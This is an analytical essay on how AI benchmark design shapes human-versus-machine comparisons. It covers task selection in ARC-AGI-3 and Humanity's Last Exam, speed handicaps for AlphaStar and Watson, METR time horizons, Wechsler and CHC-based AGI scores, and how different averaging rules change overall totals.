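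*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says the series measures the "residual gap" between present AI and human-level general intelligence, which by definition changes as AI improves. To measure this gap, designers have to choose tasks that people do better than machines. The strong form of the charge is therefore true of ARC, and the designers say so. Chollet's separate rule against testing skills learned in school already excludes arithmetic, and the games contain no numbers or letters.

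The "easy for humans" requirement is weaker than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level. If each person had only a one in five chance of finishing a game, it would still have about a 62% chance of meeting this requirement (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹).

The headline claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule. It does not mean that any one person solved them all, or that an average person would. But many of the games were manageable for ordinary people, since six or more of the ten people finished each of those games.

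### Tests that are hard for nearly everyone

A test that AI models fail can also be hard for people. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, one of which asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). When the exam first appeared in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, 8%. The selection rule largely explains these low scores, as it did model A's 0%.

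But hardly anyone would do well on this exam. A contributor who could answer only the two or three questions they had written would score about 0.1%. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a mathematician who solved half of that part and nothing else would score about 20%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3% by January 2026. The human lead on this exam comes from combining the answers of a thousand specialists, each working in their own field.

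GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. GP stands for "Google-proof", because its makers wanted questions that a web search would not settle. This reduces the advantage machines get from simple recall of published facts, but it makes the questions no easier for someone who never studied the subject. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, judged in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) that GPQA was clearly saturated.

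The charge therefore fits ARC better than these two tests. ARC's designers require people to succeed and hope that machines will fail. The rule for Humanity's Last Exam also selects against machines, but most people do even worse than machines on the questions it selects. The table compares early and later machine scores on the tests that have both.

| Test | Main selection rule | Early machine score | Later machine score |
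|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Puzzles that people solved in trials | 37.6% (December 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games that at least two of ten people finished | 0.50% (launch) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (early 2025) | Questions that leading models got wrong | 8% (launch) | 38.3% (January 2026) |

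Some of the early figures were recorded later after launch than others. ARC Prize reported 37.6% as the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, nine months after the benchmark's launch. The winner of that year's public contest scored 24%, but at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for the commercial model.

### Retiring a task once machines have mastered it

Selection continues after a test is published, because researchers stop using tasks that machines have mastered. Suppose machines outperform people on 20 of 100 skills at the start, and on ten more each year. One research group stops testing each skill as soon as machines lead on it, and another stops two years later.

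| Year | Machine-led share of all 100 skills | Machine-led share if dropped at once | Machine-led share if dropped two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 0% of 60 skills | 25% of 80 skills |
| 4 | 60% | 0% of 40 skills | 33% of 60 skills |
| 6 | 80% | 0% of 20 skills | 50% of 40 skills |

The prompt group, like the designer who samples only the dry land in Moravec's picture, never finds machines ahead. The slower group's suite always includes the last twenty skills that machines mastered, and these make up a growing share of the skills left in it. This group sees that machines are catching up but still understates their progress.

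A delay in retiring skills that machines have mastered matters more when progress is fast. If machines overtook people on 20 skills a year, a two-year delay would leave up to 40 such skills in the suite. Machines could then lead on most of the suite even though researchers were steadily retiring those skills. A machine lead on a suite therefore does not prove that researchers keep the skills that machines master.

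The ARC Prize Foundation made 2026 the last year of its ARC-AGI-2 contest and shifted its main attention to ARC-AGI-3, but it still publishes results on the older versions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the model's July 2026 scores on all three, measured at the same reasoning setting: 97.5% on the first, 88.3% on the second and 30.16% on the third. A reader who saw only the newest score would think the model was failing at ARC, though it did far better on the two older versions.

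### Which tasks researchers find interesting

Selection may also explain why machines and people seem to have opposite strengths. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examines the popular saying that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. He argues that nobody has tested it, because a test would need a fair sample of tasks and researchers pay attention only to the interesting ones.

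He divides tasks into four groups. Suppose there are 25 in each.

| Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Telling how bright an image is |
| Hard | Hard | Predicting stock prices |
| Easy | Hard | Playing football |
| Hard | Easy | Searching the web |

Suppose that, of 100 tasks, half of those that are easy for people are hard for machines, and so are half of those that are hard for people. Knowing how hard a task is for people then doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines, and the correlation between the two is 0. According to Narayanan, researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both, which programmers solve every day without remark, and serious researchers avoid the tasks that are hard for both because nobody makes progress on them. In the remaining 50 tasks, everything easy for one side is hard for the other, so the correlation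 is −1.

The same thing happens when the groups are unequal. With 40 tasks in each of the first two groups and 10 in each of the others, the correlation is +0.6, so people and machines mostly have trouble with the same tasks. Removing the first two groups still changes the correlation to −1. The apparent opposition between human and machine strengths in the remaining tasks is therefore poor evidence about tasks in general.

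Narayanan supports his account with examples rather than a count of what researchers work on. Tasks that are hard for both people and AI aren't quite as neglected as he suggests, since Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. But his examples are problems like undeciphered scripts, where there has been essentially no progress, and plausibly few people build tests from those.

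His account counts against the strong form of the charge, because in it researchers stay interested in tasks that machines do better than people. They keep working on web search, for example, because it makes people more productive. Adversarial filtering followed by a check with people would select different tasks. The filter would remove both groups that are easy for machines, and the check would remove what is hard for people, leaving only tasks like football. Researchers who wanted to protect the human lead would be expected to keep those tasks and drop web search.

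However, a task can attract research without appearing in a test of intelligence. Narayanan says that tasks which are easy for people and hard for machines make "great tests for AI progress", while he values web search for its usefulness. Researchers could be enthusiastic about both kinds of task and still build their tests mostly from the first kind. His argument shows that the field as a whole has not discarded what machines do well, but it doesn't show whether the people who write tests have.

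### How quickly the human lead on ARC-AGI-3 shrank

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50% at its launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that last score for what it calls the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. This one lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, which is close to the launch conditions, in which a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn.

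These percentages depend on how many moves a model took, so they do not show what share of the games it completed. For each level, the scorers divide the human baseline by the model's number of moves and square the result. A model that finished every game but took twice as many moves as the baseline on every level would score 25%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at the human pace, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The launch score of 0.50% was less than a tenth of that.

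Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and shorten long histories. These features had more effect than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on this harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

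Some of the human lead at launch may therefore have come from the conditions of the test. Human players could remember what they had thought a move earlier, while a model had to rely on what it had written down. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike and because a future general intelligence should manage without special help. Those are good reasons for using it to compare models with each other, but it is less obvious which harness is fairer for comparing models with people.

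Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain its model's sudden gain, and names targeted training as a plausible factor. Some evidence suggests this happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC files represent colours by numbers, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours without being told the code. The model had presumably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

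The designers keep 110 of the 135 new games private and make them deliberately unlike the public ones, which should limit how much such training helps. They had reason to be careful. Researchers at Duke University wrote software after studying three public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game the researchers had not seen and 0.0% on another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers have similar doubts about Astra and attribute its record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

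These doubts make it unclear how much machines' general ability improved, but the human lead on these games has certainly shrunk. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, though that median counts only people who finished the level. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still below the human baseline of 100%, but an ordinary player who failed to finish some of the games would also score below 100%.

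ARC Prize had predicted that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines even after machines could finish the games, because a machine would need to explore far more. Instead, once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had looked for a lasting human strength, tested nearly 500 people and built the scoring around efficiency, but the human advantage lasted less than six months.

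This makes the weak form of the charge hard to apply to ARC for long. That form was true of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by September its truth depended on the harness and on which people the systems were compared with.

The speed also suggests that a human lead at launch is often weak evidence of a permanent difference between people and machines. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but machines passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within sixteen months. If designers are trying to keep people ahead, they have to work faster and faster. ARC Prize does not take the latest scores as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation.

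### Suites selected in other ways

Some tests have no selection rule that favours people, and a few come close to having one that favours machines. Epoch AI says that reasoning benchmarks usually use text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that take an expert at most several hours, and that expert humans do better than machines. It recommends dropping at least one of these criteria, such as the requirement that humans do better.

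Its own FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. The human score therefore starts at zero. It would also be zero on the 200 questions that people missed, but Model A would have got 80% of those right. Most machines will probably fail on the open problems too, so this selection prevents people from leading without giving machines the lead.

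Other tests have a human baseline but allow scores above it. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up existing numerical programs, and a program can nearly always be made a little faster. Designers have no reason to retire such a test when machines outperform people, because it can still show which machine is better.

Evaluators can also borrow tasks that people chose for their own purposes. OpenAI's GDPval uses documents and analyses like those that professionals produce at work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI would like to see more of this, for example in law reviews and short-story competitions.

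None of these tasks was chosen because a machine failed it, so a human lead on them is better evidence than a human lead on a filtered test. The tasks still reflect human interests, and the choice of competition matters a good deal. Epoch AI's examples all involve people judging written work. Mental calculation and memory championships are also long-established human contests, and a 1950s computer would have won most of the events at a mental calculation championship.

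## What changes when speed, arithmetic and memory are scored

When a test includes a skill that favours machines, its designers still have to decide how much a machine should gain from it. A 1950s computer could have won a mental calculation championship by a second or by an hour and received the same medal. Designers can limit the machine to roughly human ability, leave its advantage out of the score, or count the advantage in full or in part. The choice can determine whether the human or the machine scores higher.

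### Holding a machine to human speed

In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command an economy and an army in real time. Professionals take more than 300 actions a minute, but critics argued that the matches were unfair because AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision, Scientific American reported. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong forum discussion, gives one critic's estimates that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and 1,500 for fractions of a second.

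A limit on the average rate does little to prevent such bursts. A program limited to 300 actions in any minute could use 100 of them in a five-second battle, a rate of 1,200 per minute, and spread the other 200 over the remaining 55 seconds. Since one battle can decide a game, the burst may matter more than the average.

Human players also make many clicks that do nothing. If a person clicks 300 times a minute and 100 of those clicks are pointless, a program that makes 280 useful clicks looks slower but makes 40% more useful clicks. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought the critics were mostly right about AlphaStar's speed. But he warned that comparing its control of the game with a person's is harder than it looks and takes more than raw counts of actions.

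DeepMind set stricter limits before the program played on public servers in 2019. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, although the game's counter might count each one as up to three actions. DeepMind (2019) reported that the program ranked above 99.8% of active players under these limits.

The case for the speed limit is that the game was designed for human hands. A program that can control every soldier separately in a battle may win without planning well, so its victory is little evidence of strategic skill, which was what most observers cared about. But speed is also part of the contest between people, and nobody slows down the fastest human player. The 2019 ranking shows that AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone without its earlier speed. That result can't settle what decided the 2018 matches, because those opponents were professionals and the 2019 program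 was newer and could play all three of the game's factions.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, had an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. This lead of 33 milliseconds is very uncertain because OpenAI found it difficult to get reliable figures for professional players. Professionals may be quicker than typical people, but anyone takes longer when they have to choose between several responses, as players constantly do.

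In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson defeated two great champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The dispute over Watson concerned the buzzer. Contestants must wait until the host has finished reading a clue and a light comes on, and the first to buzz in may answer. Anyone who presses too soon is locked out for a fraction of a second (dreeves, 2011, *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*).

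IBM's engineers first planned to let Watson buzz in electronically. The programme's makers insisted on a physical buzzer for fairness, an IBM spokeswoman told the Associated Press (2011), so the engineers gave the computer a mechanical finger. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* reports that Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen, and an electronic signal when the light came on. Watson therefore had the small delay of pressing a button, but not the much longer delay of seeing a light and starting to move. A person could beat it by anticipating the light, at the risk of pressing too early.

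In a quiz match, speed on the buzzer can matter more than knowledge. Suppose one person plays one machine, and whether one can answer a question doesn't depend on whether the other can.

| Clues each can answer | Who wins the buzzer when both know | Machine gets to answer | Person gets to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% each | Each half the time | 48% | 48% |
| 80% each | Machine always | 80% | 16% |
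| Machine 50%, person 80% | Machine always | 50% | 40% |

In the last row, the machine wins with far less knowledge. A short practice match a month before the broadcast seems to have resembled the second row. Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity* reports that the contestants answered every question correctly, so the result depended on timing. Watson finished with $4,400 and Jennings with $3,400.

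Information Today quotes Jennings as saying that games between people, too, more often go to "the fastest thumb than the fastest brain". If the buzzer usually decides the game, Watson's victory is weak evidence that it knew more than its opponents, but Watson won in much the same way as human champions do. Information Today also defended the role of speed, because people who search for information want it quickly. To find out who knew more, the organisers could have given all three contestants the same clues and a minute to write down each answer.

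### Equal time, and time that goes uncounted

Even when people and machines get equal time and are scored only on what they produce, the amount of time can decide which does better. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench's machine-learning assignments. With two hours per assignment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, and only the best attempt counted.

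Depending on the time limit, the same agents could have been described as four times as good as experts or half as good. The ranking plausibly reverses because an expert needs the first hours to understand the assignment, while an agent can test its first idea within minutes but soon stops finding better ones. A two-hour limit therefore rewards speed much more than a 32-hour limit does. The point at which people overtake agents has probably shifted with newer models. Plotting scores against time would show where that point is, which a single time limit cannot.

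METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, leaves the machine's speed out altogether. The researchers first record how long skilled people take to do each task. They then have a model attempt the tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success. Slightly rewritten, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is *h*, because a task that takes a person exactly that long gives the model an even chance. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them four hours.

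The formula doesn't include the time the machine takes. A model that finishes its one-hour tasks in three minutes has the same horizon as one that needs three hours, although it can do 60 times as much work in a day. Leaving out machine time is reasonable because METR uses human time to measure difficulty, and a model's speed depends partly on how much hardware its owner rents. But a reader who thinks a one-hour horizon means the machine works for an hour will misjudge how much it can produce.

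A measure that ignores a machine's speed can still give it credit for arithmetic. ENIAC could compute a shell's path that took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. On a suite of only such calculations, its time horizon would be at least 20 hours, whether each one took it thirty seconds or a week. METR's tasks are mostly software work, for which human time is a better guide to difficulty.

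Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also leaves speed out of its ten mental faculties, but it gives a reason and recommends that testers report speed separately. Thinking quickly depends partly on strategy and knowledge, but also on hardware and network connections, which are not mental. Speed still matters in use. A system that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time. Reporting speed separately lets readers decide how much it matters for their purpose.

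### Language models on a Wechsler test

The Wechsler tests include memory, arithmetic and speed in a person's score, so giving one to a machine seems an easy way to credit its skills in these areas. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave most of the fourth edition to ten language models. They converted the questions into written prompts, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers against those of people aged 25 to 29. On this scale the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15.

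| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | not tested |

Nine of the ten models reached at least the 99.5th percentile on working memory, which includes arithmetic and digit span. On the visual puzzles of the perceptual section, most of the models that could take images scored in the lowest 1% of people, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the 10th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three scores average about 124, well above the human average, even though nine people in ten would do better on the puzzles. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their low visual scores are not a guide to present systems.

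GPT-4o's scores for working memory and perceptual reasoning were 92 points apart. About one person in a thousand has a gap that large. A person's score on one gives some indication of their score on the other, but for GPT-4o it was badly misleading.

The test also gives much less credit for memory than it seems to. Its forward digit span stops at nine digits, which all ten models repeated, as do 17.5% of people in their late twenties. The Manchester Baby had room for about 300 digits but could have scored no higher. Gemini Nano, a small model meant to run on a device's own chip, repeated all nine digits forwards but only three backwards, fewer than almost anyone in their late twenties. Nano could evidently copy a list but not rearrange it, and extending the forward test to 300 digits would have given it more credit for copying without revealing this weakness.

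The models had an advantage because they could refer back to the written prompt as they answered, while a person hears the digits once and has to remember them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions helped the models in this way. They left out the timed subtests because they saw no way to compare models fairly with people on them. Without a speed score, they could not calculate an overall IQ.

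### Speed and memory in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does include speed. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

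| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

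Including speed and the three memory abilities lowers both models' scores here, although it should raise them if tests understate machines by leaving these abilities out. Without them, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 77% (46 points out of 60), and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%.

GPT-5 does badly on speed partly because the category covers ten different skills, worth 1% each. Both models earned points only for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The other skills include reacting to a sound or a flash, picking out the odd voice, and moving a pointer to close browser tabs. GPT-5 processed images and sound slowly, and any time it spent "thinking" counted against it. ENIAC, which could do 5,000 additions a second, would have earned the point for fast arithmetic and little else.

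A machine earns the full point for a speed skill by matching an average well-educated adult, and gets no extra credit for being faster. Without this cap, the total would be meaningless. Suppose a model reads 1,200 times as fast as a person, or roughly 50,000 words in ten seconds. If the score rose in proportion, reading speed alone would contribute 1,200 points instead of one, and GPT-5's total would be 1,256%. That is more than twelve times the mark for AGI, even though GPT-5 scores zero for storing new memories.

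That zero is surprising, since exact storage was one of the first things machines did better than people. One sample task is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, which a computer could do perfectly by saving the conversation to a file. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the model itself to learn from experience, and they regard very long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", or ways of using one strength to hide a weakness. They compare a model's inability to learn this way to amnesia.

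*A bad definition of AGI*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, objects that this boundary is arbitrary. If search tools hide a weakness in memory, writing out intermediate steps hides a weakness in reasoning, yet GPT-5 was allowed to do that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead proposes testing a system with whatever tools are built into it, though it admits that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under that rule, GPT-5 with a file for its notes would probably have scored above zero on exact recall. Whether a machine's earliest advantage counts therefore depends on whether the tester treats its tools as part of the machine.

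Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could also be reasonable, and they warn that a total score can hide a crippling weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory specifies the list of abilities but not their weights, the rules on memory or the method of combining the scores. It adds that a test with standard procedures for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. GPT-4o's Wechsler scores support this caution.

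Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which domains to score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the version of the theory they used has six more domains, mostly sensory and motor, which they left out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. If GPT-5 had scored zero on six extra domains of equal weight, its total would have been 36%. Goldfeder and colleagues object instead that a definition based on an educated adult is too narrow, since human thinking isn't general.

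That 2026 model of coevolution still relies on the 2025 scores, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure describes an AI model from 2025, so it is not a measure of current systems.

### Five ways to average the same scores

How the scores are combined can matter more than which skills are tested. Suppose scores measure rates of work, and a person scores 1 on each of five skills. A machine scores 1,000 for arithmetic, 100 for exact storage, 100 for reading speed, 0.5 for judging a plan and 0.1 for learning an unfamiliar job. The machine does a thousand sums in the time a person takes to do one, but needs ten hours to learn what a person learns in an hour.

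The plain mean adds the scores and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root. The capped mean treats every score above 1 as 1 before averaging. The harmonic mean divides five by the sum of 1/score. The minimum is the lowest score. The table also shows what happens if the machine improves, or if the test drops the three skills that favour the machine.

| Rule | All five skills | Arithmetic ten times faster | Weakest skill doubled | Last two skills only |
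|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 240 | 2,040 | 240 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 14 | 22 | 16 | 0.22 |
| Capped mean | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

How much the critics' complaint matters depends on how the scores are combined. Dropping arithmetic, storage and reading speed lowers the plain mean from 240 to 0.30, which takes the machine from far ahead to well behind, but it doesn't change the minimum.

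The plain mean measures total output. If the machine divides its day equally among the five skills, it produces 240 times as much as a person who does the same, provided that each unit of work is worth the same no matter how many are produced. That condition rarely holds. ENIAC could compute 2,880 trajectories a day, but once the Army had its firing tables, further trajectories were worth very little.

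The plain mean also depends on whose scores are set to 1. If the machine's are, the person scores 0.001, 0.01, 0.01, 2 and 10, which average 2.4. By the plain mean, then, the machine is 240 times as good as the person, yet the person is 2.4 times as good as the machine. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, because the machine scores 13.8 when the person is set to 1, and the person scores 1/13.8 when the machine is. It measures the machine's typical advantage as a ratio. But it treats every doubling alike, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 in arithmetic makes up for falling from 0.1 to 0.05 in learning.

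The capped mean measures how broad a machine's abilities are. A score of 0.72 means that the machine covers about 72% of what a person can do, and more speed at arithmetic cannot raise it. Hendrycks and colleagues' total works in roughly this way. But the score can never exceed 1, so a machine a thousand times better than people at everything would tie with an ordinary adult, and the whole history of AI would appear as machines catching up with people.

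An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a different rule. Suppose a job has five parts, one for each skill, and each part takes a person an hour. The machine does the first three in about a minute and a quarter altogether, but needs two hours for the fourth and ten for the fifth. It takes about 12 hours to do the person's five hours of work, so its overall speed is 0.42 of the person's, which is the harmonic mean of its five relative speeds. Making its arithmetic infinitely fast would save less than four seconds. If the scores measured quality instead, and one bad part would spoil the whole job, the lowest score would be the better guide.

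The same machine would be very useful to an employer who kept the worker. If the machine did the first three parts and the person did the other two, they would finish in just over two hours, about two and a half times as fast as the person alone. None of the five averages gives this figure, because each covers only the case where the machine does everything.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied several of these rules to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. He objects that a plain mean lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. His alternative uses the generalised mean,

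*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

where the *s* are the scores and a lower *p* punishes weak abilities more. Setting *p* to 1 gives the plain mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as it falls without limit, the minimum. Fourati calculates the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Model | Plain mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's combined measure |
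|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati's plain mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean of 16 depends on how small that number is, and would have been about 39 if he had used 1%.

Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic because its scores are close to those on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24 is close to the 18% that its strongest version scored on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on another test. But these percentages have no common unit, and the matches may be coincidences. The harmonic mean, which Fourati considers too harsh, gives GPT-5 a score of 0. That is also hard to accept as a measure of usefulness, since many people found GPT-5 useful despite its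 lack of long-term memory by supplying the necessary information each time.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a similar profile without settling on a total. The profile would score a system on each faculty by the percentage of people it outperforms. This moves the cap from the average adult's performance to that of the best adult in the sample, so a machine that calculates slightly faster than everyone in the sample would get the same score as one that calculates a million times faster.
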